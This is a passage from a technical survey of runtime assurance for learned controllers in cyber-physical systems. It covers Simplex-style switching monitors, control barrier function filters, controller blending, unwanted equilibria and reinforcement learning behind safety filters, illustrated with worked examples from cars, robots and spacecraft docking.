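Enlarging the set of states that the monitor can prove recoverable also gives the learned controller more freedom. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), which follows a 2014 conference paper of the same title by Bak, Johnson and colleagues, combines a region computed offline with a reachability computation during operation, as the spacecraft monitor of Abate and colleagues does. The learned controller can then keep control when the system leaves the offline region, provided the monitor can show in time that recovery is still possible.

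The team tried this on an inverted pendulum with limited control force and could verify a region more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. Utilization may grow by much less, because a learned controller that usually keeps the pendulum near upright seldom enters the added states. The team also ran the computation on ARM processors and on AVR microcontrollers, which are small, cheap chips. They describe this as the first real-time reachability computation of its kind on embedded hardware.

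A monitor that relies on such computations needs a fallback for when one doesn't finish in time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) provides one by always keeping a complete escape plan in memory. The plan is a list of commands that keeps the machine safe if it carries them out in order and then repeats the last one forever. For a car, the last command could be to stay stopped.

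At each step, the learned controller proposes a command and the backup controller extends it into a full plan. The monitor checks this plan by simulation or, if there are disturbances, by computing reachable sets. It replaces the stored plan with the new one if the new one is safe, and keeps the stored plan if the new one is unsafe or the check takes too long. The machine then carries out the first command in the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from the plan.

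Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², and the monitor checks ten times a second. At 27.5 metres from a wall, the learned controller proposes to hold its speed for one step. The backup would then brake fully, so the plan needs 27 metres, 2 at constant speed and 25 to stop, and the monitor accepts it. At the next step the car is 25.5 metres from the wall, and the same proposal would again need 27 metres, so the monitor rejects it. The car instead follows the stored plan, which now calls for full braking, and stops half a metre from the wall.

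Designers don't have to verify the backup, because the monitor checks each plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejects every new plan would meet this condition, so they also prove that the learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

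In one case study, 15 simulated F-16 aircraft start on a circle and must cross it. When neural networks alone fly them, two collide. With the monitor, all 15 cross while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like a roundabout.

Miller and colleagues class this architecture as safe only if every harmless state is also recoverable. That condition seems unnecessary if the monitor accepts only plans that remain safe forever, since this already excludes the trap in the three-state example. A more serious limitation is that a stored list of commands can't respond to disturbances, so each plan must be safe under every disturbance the model allows. A fixed list can stop a car safely despite some wind, but it can't balance a pendulum for long. In systems like the pendulum, the plan has to end by switching to a controller that uses new measurements.

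### Recovery regions that depend on the conditions

A recoverable set computed offline usually has to work for all the conditions the machine might meet, which makes it small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026) compute a separate region for each range of conditions and combine only the relevant ones during operation. They tested this on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path, where the relevant condition is how sharply the path bends. The backup might recover from a given position if the path bends towards the robot, but not if it bends away.

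Offline, the team divides the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, a program divides the robot's possible distances and heading errors into small cells. It keeps a cell if the backup can bring the robot from anywhere in it to a stable region around the path without exceeding the 1-metre limit. The computation took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup.

In operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery and accepts a state only if that state is in the region for all of them. This rules out fewer states than checking against every possible curvature, so the learned controller can operate in more of them. However, the guarantee then depends on the curvature estimate. Fitting a curve to many points on the path smooths out noise but can miss a sharp bend, while using only a few points makes the estimate sensitive to noise.

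The monitor also has two backups. The slower one drives at 1 m/s and recovers from more states, while the faster one drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The learned controller may continue as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor may switch to a faster backup but never to a slower one, so it can't alternate between them. In simulation with both backups, the robot drifted an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the monitor intervened. With only one, the average was 0.41 or 0.39 metres, depending on the backup.

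The most informative result concerns how far ahead the monitor predicts the effect of the proposed command. The team injected steering faults and measured the largest distance from the path:

| Prediction | Simulation with the design model | Simulation with wheel slip, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not reported | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
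| 0.5 s | Not reported | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not reported | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in 4,000 simulated runs that used the design model's equations, but failed in every configuration on the real robot. The design model leaves out wheel slip and actuator delay, and a longer prediction provides a buffer against them. The team found its length by trial, and only the 0.75-second prediction kept the robot within 1 metre in every configuration. The second backup gave the learned controller more freedom but introduced a new way to fail. With a 0.5-second prediction, each backup succeeded by itself, but the pair failed three times, when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup.

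Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the robot around an urban test track. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These runs used a prediction of 0.6 seconds. Three good runs are weak evidence that 0.6 seconds is long enough, since 0.5 seconds had failed on the circular paths and the team had not tested 0.6 seconds there.

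The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst in each 50-millisecond control period. Most of the computation had been done offline, so the robot gained some of the freedom of an online check while adding very little computation time during operation.

### Giving control back

As before, h is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. A simple monitor engages the backup when h is at or below a small positive threshold ε. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues prints this inequality reversed, which would engage the backup deep inside the safe set and release it near the edge. Their condition for monitors that simulate the backup is also reversed, since it describes when a state is safe rather than when to switch.

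An unlatched monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the trigger condition no longer holds. A latched monitor keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular state, or a person deciding to switch back. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. A latched monitor has to record that it has intervened, because the current state alone doesn't determine which controller should be in charge.

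Unlatched release can cause chattering, which is rapid switching between the two controllers. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall. The monitor calculates stopping distance using a braking rate of 5 m/s², in case the road is wet, so it triggers the brakes 40 metres from the wall. The road is dry, and the car slows at 8 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking, the car has about 1.2 metres more than the calculated stopping distance, so an unlatched monitor returns control. If the learned controller then holds its speed, the car travels about 2 metres in the next tenth of a second, and the brakes come on again.

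In this example the brakes come on nearly four times a second. The car slows at about 5 m/s² on average, the rate used in the monitor's calculation, although its brakes are stronger than that. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board and make the ride unpleasant. Delay makes the swings larger, because the car moves further past the threshold before the brakes take effect.

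The usual remedy is hysteresis, a release threshold set higher than the trigger, as in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the monitor in this example releases the brakes only once the car has 6 metres to spare, the brakes stay on for nearly 0.6 seconds and off for about 0.4, so they come on about once a second. The learned controller still has control about 40% of the time, about the same as before. If the monitor instead holds the brakes until the car has stopped, the brakes don't chatter, but the car stops 15 metres from the wall and the learned controller has no control while it brakes.

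The right gap between the thresholds depends on how quickly the machine can recover. Desai and colleagues use two very different gaps on the same drone. For obstacle avoidance, they return control to the main controller as soon as the trigger condition stops holding, so the only gap is the time between checks. For the battery, the backup lands the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and the main controller regains control only once the charge is above 85%. With a narrow gap, the drone would take off after a brief recharge and soon have to land again.

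The black-box architecture has no gap either. The monitor can reject the learned controller's plan at one step and accept a new one at the next, so the rule itself doesn't prevent chattering.

Jäger and colleagues' monitor creates a gap indirectly, by triggering at the edge of the large recovery region but returning control only inside the much smaller stable region around the path. They also tried shrinking the release region by a further 10% or 20%, measured by the function that defines it. This had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed, and they suggest the extra hysteresis may be unnecessary.

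Hysteresis reduces how often the system switches controllers, but it doesn't make each switch smoother. If the backup can only brake at full force, passengers feel a jolt every time it takes over. Avoiding the jolt requires a filter that gradually corrects the learned controller's command, which usually takes more computation than switching to a backup.

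## Correcting gradually as the margin shrinks

A gradual filter limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe set and tightens that limit as the edge gets closer, instead of switching controllers at a threshold. The filter leaves the learned controller's commands unchanged far from the edge, alters them slightly as the system gets closer, and applies the full correction only at the edge.

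### The barrier condition

As before, h is a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The system stays inside if h never decreases when it is zero, a rule known as Nagumo's condition. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, point out that this rule is impractical by itself because the edge has no volume. A monitor that checks ten times a second would almost never find the system exactly on the edge.

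The filter therefore applies a condition throughout the safe set:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the set, the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Inside the set, h may fall, but no faster than α(h). If at every state in the set some available command satisfies the condition, h is a barrier function.

The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant. If h falls as fast as this allows, it shrinks by 63% every 1/k seconds and never reaches zero.

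### The closest permitted command

At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the condition. If the proposed command satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Engineers call this method active set invariance filtering.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres west of a wall, its controller sets its velocity directly, and k is 1 per second. The condition limits its eastward speed to 2 m/s. If the learned controller proposes 5 m/s east and 1 m/s north, the filter commands 2 m/s east and 1 m/s north. A backup that stopped the robot would also have cancelled the harmless northward motion.

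Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give a formula for the correction when there is a single constraint and the command affects the motion linearly. Let η be the rate of change of h under the proposed command, plus α(h). If η is negative, the proposed command falls short of the condition by −η. Let g be the vector that gives the effect of each part of the command on the rate of change of h. The filter then adds the correction

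−ηg/|g|².

In the example, η is −5 + 2 = −3. Each extra metre per second eastward makes h fall faster by the same amount, so g is −1 eastward and 0 northward. The correction is 3 m/s to the west.

With several constraints, the computer usually has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Designers can choose how to measure closeness. In a car, for example, they could count a change in steering as larger than a change in braking, so that the filter tends to brake rather than steer.

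### Timing set by α

The function α determines when the filter starts to act and how hard it has to correct. Suppose a vehicle moves straight towards a wall and its controller commands the approach speed v directly. If h is the distance to the wall, its rate of change is −v, and with α(h) = kh the condition becomes

v ≤ kh.

At 10 metres from the wall, the highest permitted speed is 5 m/s for k = 0.5 and 20 m/s for k = 2.

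If the learned controller always proposes 10 m/s, the filter with k = 0.5 starts to slow the vehicle 20 metres from the wall, and the filter with k = 2 starts at 5 metres. From then on, the speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the wall. The deceleration is k times the speed, so it starts at 5 m/s² for k = 0.5 and 20 m/s² for k = 2.

With k = 0.5, the vehicle starts slowing earlier and takes 6 seconds to go from 20 metres to 1 metre from the wall, compared with 2.3 seconds with k = 2. As k increases further, the filter behaves more like a monitor that does nothing until the vehicle reaches the edge and then applies the full correction. The time between decisions also limits k. At ten decisions a second, a k above 10 would let the vehicle hit the wall before the next decision.

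### Why limited braking needs a different barrier

A real car can't change its speed instantly. Following the limit v = kh requires braking at k times the current speed, so a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can follow it only at speeds up to 16 m/s for k = 0.5, or 4 m/s for k = 2. A car travelling at 10 m/s with k = 2 would start braking 5 metres from the wall. It needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at 4.5 m/s.

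A smaller k avoids the crash but makes the car slow down earlier than it needs to. At 20 m/s, k can be at most 0.4, so the car must start slowing 50 metres from the wall, twice its stopping distance. The condition v ≤ kh also doesn't contain the braking command that the filter is supposed to adjust, because the brakes act on the car's acceleration rather than directly on its speed.

The solution is to build the barrier from the recoverable set. For a car at distance d with braking b, h is again the spare distance d − v²/(2b), which changes at −v(1 + a/b) under an acceleration a. The barrier condition then becomes

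a ≤ b(kT − 1), where T = h/v.

T is the time available, as defined earlier for a car that holds its speed. The car can continue at that speed until T falls to 1/k seconds. After that it must brake, and the required braking rises towards b as T approaches zero but never exceeds it, so the brakes can satisfy the condition for any k.

The table shows what happens to a car at 20 m/s with b = 8 m/s² if the learned controller never brakes:

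| Filter | Time available when braking starts | Distance from the wall | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, k = 0.5 | 2 s | 65 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| Gradual, k = 2 | 0.5 s | 35 m | 7.8 m/s² |
| Switching at the last workable moment | 0 s | 25 m | 8 m/s² |

These figures are for brakes that respond immediately. With a half-second reaction delay, the filter with k = 2 would fail because time would run out before its first gentle braking took effect. A gradual filter therefore needs a buffer for delay, as a switching monitor does.

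### Four filters on a docking spacecraft

Dunlap and colleagues compared gradual and switching filters in a simulation of one spacecraft approaching another. The approaching craft has a mass of 12 kg, and its thrusters produce up to 1 newton along each axis. Its speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus 0.0041 m/s for every metre between the two craft, which is about 4.3 m/s at one kilometre. Its speed along each axis must also stay below 10 m/s. The main controller flies aggressively towards the target and does not account for either limit.

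The team built two filters with a formula for the safe set and two that simulate a backup controller instead. The backup steers the craft to an orbit around the target that it can follow indefinitely without using fuel. In each pair, one filter switches and the other corrects gradually.

The gradual filter that simulates the backup has no formula for h. It predicts the next 5 seconds under the backup and applies a barrier condition at sampled points along the predicted path. The present command affects every later point, so the filter also computes how sensitive each point is to the present state.

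Each simulation started 9.85 kilometres from the target, with one decision a second. All four filters kept the craft within its limits:

| Filter | Behaviour near the limits | Computing time relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, formula | Held the craft on the edge of the safe set | 1.00 |
| Gradual, formula | Acted before the edge and never touched it | 3.25 |
| Switching, simulated backup | Chattered between the two controllers | 11.31 |
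| Gradual, simulated backup | Looked identical to the gradual filter with a formula | 13.33 |

The computing times are averages over 100 simulations. Gradual correction more than tripled computing time when the filter used a formula, but added only 18% when it simulated the backup, because the simulation took most of the time. Dunlap and colleagues recommend gradual filters for physical testing and operation if the computer is fast enough, and switching filters where processing power is limited.

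The evidence on behaviour is more limited because it comes from one simulation of each filter. The paper also doesn't give the α it used, so it is unclear how much earlier the gradual filters would start correcting with a different α.

Limited thrust matters here in the same way as limited braking. The paper's proof that the thrusters can enforce the speed limit appears to leave out the craft's mass. With the mass included, the thrusters can accelerate the craft by only 0.083 m/s² along one axis. This is too weak for the 41 m/s that the distance-based limit alone would allow at 10 kilometres. The 10 m/s limit seems to solve this problem, at least for a straight approach along one axis, where the craft needs at most about 0.07 m/s² of acceleration.

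Designers can also combine the two approaches. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a filter that corrects the main controller from moment to moment, with a latched backup in case the filter is not enough or an operator wants to investigate strange behaviour.

### Smaller corrections, made more often

Hobbs and colleagues describe barrier-function filters as smooth and minimally invasive. The filters are minimally invasive in the narrow sense that they output the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the barrier condition. But the condition also rules out commands that move the system towards the edge too quickly, even when recovery would still be possible and a switching monitor would allow them.

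*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) provides data to test the claim. It applies the same four kinds of filter to neural networks that learned to dock a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions. The networks in the table trained without a filter, using one of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. Some received a penalty during training for breaking the safety limits. Each cell gives the average number of steps per run in which the filter intervened, followed by the average size of the correction:

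| Network | How the filter finds the safe set | Switching | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no penalty | Simulated backup | 40, 2.00 | 327, 0.37 |
| SAC, no penalty | Formula | 129, 0.42 | 280, 0.39 |
| PPO, no penalty | Simulated backup | 191, 2.54 | 337, 0.84 |
| PPO, no penalty | Formula | 269, 0.85 | 320, 0.98 |
| PPO, penalty | Simulated backup | 0.6, 0.64 | 138, 0.24 |
| PPO, penalty | Formula | 1.0, 0.05 | 135, 0.24 |

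The gradual filters intervened more often in every row. With a simulated backup, they also made much smaller corrections. For the SAC networks, the switching filter left 96% of commands unchanged, compared with 67% for the gradual one.

If the reported size is the average change per intervention, the total correction is that size multiplied by the number of interventions. With a simulated backup, this total was about 50% larger under the gradual filter for the SAC networks but about 40% smaller for the PPO networks without a penalty, so neither approach is consistently less intrusive by this measure.

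Among the filters with a formula, the gradual filter did not make consistently smaller corrections than the switching filter, probably because of the switching filter's backup. In the docking comparison by Dunlap and colleagues, the backup for the switching filter with a formula applies just enough thrust to hold the craft at the limit. If the filter here works the same way, it makes small corrections even though it switches. A large jolt can therefore come from a harsh backup rather than from switching itself.

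The switching and gradual filters differed most clearly on the networks trained with a penalty. Without a filter, these networks broke a limit in only about one step per run. The switching filters intervened about as often, while the gradual ones altered more than 130 of about 750 to 800 commands. Most of these changes were nuisance interventions, but they did little harm to the task. The networks docked successfully in 68% of runs with the formula-based gradual filter and 69% without it.

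The comparison is inexact. The unfiltered results differ between the groups, which suggests that each filter had its own set of trained networks. The SAC networks also seldom docked, so their figures mostly come from controllers that were failing at the task. But the difference in the number of interventions is too large and too consistent for these problems to explain all of it.

### Blending the two controllers

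A filter can also correct gradually by mixing the learned controller's command with the backup's. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, do this with a design called AutoSafe, which applies

(1 − λ) × learned command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ rises from 0 deep inside the safe set to 1 on its edge. If both commands are within simple actuator limits, such as a maximum force in each direction, so is the mixture.

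If the safety margin changes linearly between the learned command and the backup command, the smallest sufficient weight on the backup is simple to calculate. For example, if the learned command would leave a margin of −2 and the backup command a margin of 6, a mixture with 25% of the backup command brings the margin to zero. Uncertainty about the learned command would require a larger share of the backup command.

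Estimating this uncertainty during learning is unreliable, so AutoSafe uses a fixed form for the weight. With m for the safety margin, scaled to run from 0 on the edge to 1 deep inside, the weight is

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The parameter p sets the timing, much as α does in a barrier filter. Halfway to the edge, at m = 0.5, the backup's share is 38% for p = 1 but only 8% for p = 5. At m = 0.1, the shares are 85% and 60%. AutoSafe learns p together with the controller. In tests with a pole balanced on a cart, p rose when the learned controller's target was further from the backup's, and the higher p reduced the backup's influence.

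Blending alone doesn't guarantee safety. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average of their commands may lead straight into it. AutoSafe therefore also switches full control to the backup when the monitor detects an imminent violation. This switch also limits the damage if training produces a p that delays the correction too long.

The team compared AutoSafe with a switching filter and a barrier filter on four simulated tasks. Each cell gives the average total reward, where higher is better, followed by the average number of safety violations over five training runs:

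| Task | AutoSafe | Switching | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 478, 0 | 385, 0 | 448, 44 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −131, 0 | −124, 0 | −143, 13 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a target | 741, 0 | 18, 50 | 132, 877 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground | 2,015, 0 | 1,881, 0.2 | 13, 17,502 |

AutoSafe had no violations and the highest reward of the three on every task except glucose regulation, where switching did better. On the walking task, its lead over switching was smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain was on the quadrotor, where Cao and colleagues attribute switching's poor results to abrupt interventions that disrupted learning. AutoSafe's earlier corrections may also have acted as a buffer, which would explain why it avoided the 50 violations.

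The barrier filter's violations are weak evidence against barrier filters in general. A filter with an accurate model and a barrier that the actuators can enforce should have almost no violations, so this filter probably lacked one or both.

Another method in the comparison, AdaLam, also blends the two controllers, but it sets the weight to improve performance and doesn't explicitly enforce safety. It averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor, and the number varied very widely between runs. This supports keeping a switch as a backup to the blend.

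Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe on a real cart and pole, with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, issuing 50 commands a second. Over three runs, the controller improved while operating safely, and the backup's share of the command declined. The method still needs a good model in advance, because the monitor and the backup are derived from it.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is heading for a target directly behind a round obstacle. Near the obstacle, the filter removes the part of the velocity that would cause a collision and leaves the part that runs along the surface. If the robot approaches head-on, no part of its velocity runs along the surface, so it stops in front of the obstacle.

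Engineers call such a resting point an unwanted equilibrium. It always lies on the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. When the filter alters a command, h falls at exactly the fastest permitted rate, α(h). At rest, h isn't changing, so α(h) must be zero, which happens only when h = 0.

The equilibrium is more dangerous if it is stable. If it is unstable, a small disturbance is enough to send the robot around the obstacle, but a stable equilibrium pulls the robot back and traps any robot that starts nearby.

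Whether the robot gets stuck can depend on the learned controller. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 3 metres from the target, so the robot stops 4 metres from the target. The controller commands a forward speed of p₁ for each metre of forward distance to the target and a sideways speed of p₂ for each metre of sideways distance. If the robot is y metres to one side of the stopping point, the forward command pushes it around the curved surface at about 4p₁y, while the sideways command pushes it back at p₂y. The robot is trapped if p₂ is more than four times p₁, so a controller that lines up with the target quickly can get stuck where one that lines up more slowly would slide past.

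Chen and colleagues use simulation to tune the main controller, α and the measure of closeness together, so that more starting points lead to the target. They tested this on a simple robot whose controller sets its velocity directly:

| Safe set | Unwanted equilibria before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of a disc | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside of one round obstacle | One, stable | One, apparently unstable |
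| A walled area with five elliptical obstacles | Four, three of them stable | Some left, all unstable |

After tuning, every simulated path stayed in the safe set and reached the target. With one round obstacle, a linear controller with this kind of filter can do no better than a single unstable equilibrium. Some paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a path on the dividing line passes on neither side.

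Removing these traps is harder for a learned controller. Chen and colleagues' method changes the controller as well as the filter, and the controller they tuned was linear with a few parameters. A filter that treats a neural network as a black box can still keep the system safe, but it can't ensure that the system reaches its target. Retraining the network can create a new trap even if the filter stays the same, so developers have to test for progress again after each change. Chen and colleagues also review earlier work in which filtered systems circled forever or drifted away without limit, so testing only for a stationary robot would miss some failures.

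## Controllers that learn behind a safety filter

Many controllers train with the filter already running, so that trial and error doesn't damage the machine. The filter then affects what the controller learns, because reinforcement learning improves a controller using the situations it has been in and the rewards that followed, and the filter limits which situations it encounters.

### Early and late intervention during training

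For the car that can brake at 8 m/s², a filter that requires 1.5 seconds of time available allows at most 11.3 m/s at 25 metres from the wall. The controller never collects data there at 15 or 20 m/s, so it can't learn to use those speeds, although they are safe. A filter that intervenes only at the last moment when braking still works allows up to 20 m/s, so the training data can cover every state from which the car can still stop.

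The late filter also lets the controller collect data close to the edge, where braking a tenth of a second late turns a stop into a 5.7 m/s impact. A controller in training is likely to reach the edge more often than a finished one because it is still trying out commands. If training takes 150,000 steps, the filter intervenes in a fifth of them, and one intervention in 1,000 fails, there will be about 30 failures before the controller enters service.

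*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* compares filters during training across 880 neural networks, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and reward. With the PPO algorithm, networks behind gradual filters learned to dock a simulated spacecraft earlier in training, but networks behind switching filters reached high overall scores sooner. The researchers attribute the higher scores to exploration. A switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the data are more varied, while gradual corrections restrict the controller more and produce many similar samples. On Cao and colleagues' quadrotor, however, abrupt switching disrupted learning, so the better choice probably depends on the task.

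The benefit of training behind a filter also depends on the learning algorithm. PPO gained more than SAC. SAC tends to choose commands it has seldom tried, and the filter keeps replacing those commands near the edge of the safe region.

In the study's three-dimensional docking task, the gradual filter that simulates a backup was so restrictive that it altered practically every command. Networks trained behind it docked in 3% of runs with the filter on and in none without it. The filter itself was the problem, since networks trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking the speed limits, docked in 80% of runs by themselves and in only 3% with this filter on.

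### When filtering costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a controller loses nothing in the long run by training behind a perfect filter. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe command and never changes a proposed command that is already safe. Because random disturbances can affect the next state, a command counts as safe only if every possible next state is still in the viability kernel.

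The proof also assumes that every training run starts in the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the physics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. Three results follow:

- The system never leaves the kernel during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, provided it still explores enough. The filter is a fixed rule that turns proposals into effects, so the algorithm can treat it as part of the environment.
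- If the trained controller's score is within ε of the best possible score behind the filter, then the controller and filter together are within ε of the best score that any controller can achieve without ever risking failure.

The third result follows from the equation for the best achievable score. Let φ(s, a) be the filter's output when the controller proposes command a in state s, let r be the reward for one step, and let γ be the discount factor. The best score V behind the filter satisfies

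V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state) }.

The filter never outputs an unsafe command and leaves every safe one unchanged, so the possible values of φ(s, a) are exactly the safe commands. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe commands, which gives the equation for the best controller that never risks failure. This equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so the two best scores are equal.

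The proof requires the largest safe set because a filter built on a smaller one rejects some safe commands. If the reward increases with the car's speed at 25 metres from the wall, the best safe controller reaches 20 m/s there, but a controller trained behind the filter with a 1.5-second margin cannot exceed 11.3 m/s however long it trains.

Oh and colleagues require a "sufficiently permissive" filter, which in their theorem means one that passes every safe command. The same argument works for any filter that never outputs an unsafe command and passes the commands that the best safe controller would use. For example, a filter that forbids fast driving doesn't reduce performance if the task is to park slowly. But designers seldom know the best behaviour before training, so they usually can't check this condition in advance.

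The other assumptions are also demanding. If wind follows a normal distribution, a gust of any strength is possible, so there may be no state from which failure is impossible. The filter's output must depend only on the current state and the proposed command, so a latched monitor qualifies only if the state includes which controller is in charge. The result concerns performance at the end of training and gives no bound on how long training takes.

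### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. In one task, the car drives to a goal inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the other, it earns rewards for driving fast around a circle inside the wall. The car has 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task, but exact methods for finding the kernel handle about six state variables.

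The team therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback controller and a value function, a network that estimates whether a state is safe. They used these to build two filters. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the command only if the car reaches a safe stop.

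In five training runs on each task, the rollout-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either of the two comparison methods that trained without a filter. With either filter, the final scores matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter gave the fastest learning and the highest score. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall leads to many unsafe attempts without the filter, while the filter concentrates the data on useful driving.

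Both filters used a learned fallback, so the difference in violations comes from how each located the boundary. As in the black-box architecture, checking each manoeuvre compensates for an unverified fallback. A learned boundary weakens the guarantee because an error in the network's estimate can let an unsafe command through.

The zero also covers only the training of the task controllers, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The safety policy had trained for 2 million steps beforehand. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real car those steps could include many crashes. A safe recovery is also easier to confirm for a car than for an aircraft, because a car can stop.

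The rollout-based filter accepts only states from which this fallback can stop the car within 100 steps, so it isn't perfect in the theorem's sense. The good scores are evidence that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough for a particular task.

### Controllers that rely on the filter

The optimality result applies to the controller and filter together. Suppose the mass with limited braking must come to rest at the obstacle as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to accelerate fully until the state reaches the edge of the kernel and then brake fully. A controller that always proposes full acceleration does this behind a perfect filter, because the filter supplies the braking. Its score is already the best possible, so training does not push the controller to learn to brake. Without the filter, the same controller would drive a mass that starts at rest two units away into the obstacle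 at a speed of 2.

The team behind *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* looked for this dependence by testing every trained network with the filter on and with it off. The table shows the results for PPO in the two-dimensional docking task. The penalty is a small deduction from the reward for each step in which the filter intervenes, and the last column gives the average number of steps per run in which the craft broke a speed limit:

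| Filter during training | Penalty | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, formula | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching, formula | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switching, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switching, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Gradual, formula | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Gradual, formula | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
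| Gradual, simulated backup | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Gradual, simulated backup | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Networks trained without a penalty behind three of the four filters docked in more than 90% of runs with the filter on, but in about a third or fewer with it off. Networks trained behind the switching filter with a formula broke a speed limit in 155 of about 230 steps per run when the filter was off. Their docking rate alone makes them seem independent of the filter, because a run counts as a successful dock even if the craft flew too fast on the way.

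The team found that controllers sometimes become dependent on the filter. Among networks trained in the same way, the random numbers used in training determined which ones did. On the easier pendulum task, PPO networks trained behind a filter, with or without the penalty, balanced equally well when the team switched the filter off.

Networks trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, docked by themselves in 68% to 93% of runs and seldom broke a limit. Four groups trained the same way produced that range, so differences of 20 percentage points between filters may be due to chance. The team found the penalty for breaking limits the most effective overall, but recommends a filter with an intervention penalty when training itself must be safe.

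*Learning When to Act* contains a more extreme case. Its controllers normally learn both the command and the time until the next decision. When the time was fixed and a controller learned only the command, the monitor overrode it on 80.6% of steps in the pendulum task, so the backup was doing most of the balancing.

The same paper shows that training behind a filter can help. Without the override and the penalty for triggering it, the average time between decisions fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum. A measure of deviation from the target doubled on a cart and pole and tripled on a quadrotor. The test removed the override and the penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

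### Penalties for triggering the filter

In principle, an intervention penalty doesn't lower the best achievable performance, because the controller can avoid the penalty by proposing the command that the filter would have substituted, provided the filter would accept that command. The controller that always accelerates towards the obstacle would be penalized whenever the filter braked, so the penalty would encourage it to learn to brake on its own.

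In the two-dimensional docking task, the penalty worked best for PPO networks behind the switching filter that uses a formula. It cut interventions from 242 to about one per run, and the networks then stayed almost entirely within the limits by themselves. Behind the other three filters, 108 to 205 interventions per run remained. In the three-dimensional task, the penalty cut interventions from about 150 per run to almost none behind both switching filters. Behind the gradual filter with a formula, they fell from 296 to 65, while the gradual filter with a simulated backup still altered almost every command.

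The size of the penalties probably explains much of the difference between the filters. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points from the score, so 200 interventions subtracted only 0.2, while docking added 1. Each step above the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1, a hundred times the intervention penalty. The switching filter with a formula seems to have held the craft slightly above the limit, which would have added the larger penalty to most interventions. In two dimensions, networks that trained behind this filter without penalties averaged a score of −22.5 with the filter on, which is consistent with losing about 0.1 points at nearly every intervention.

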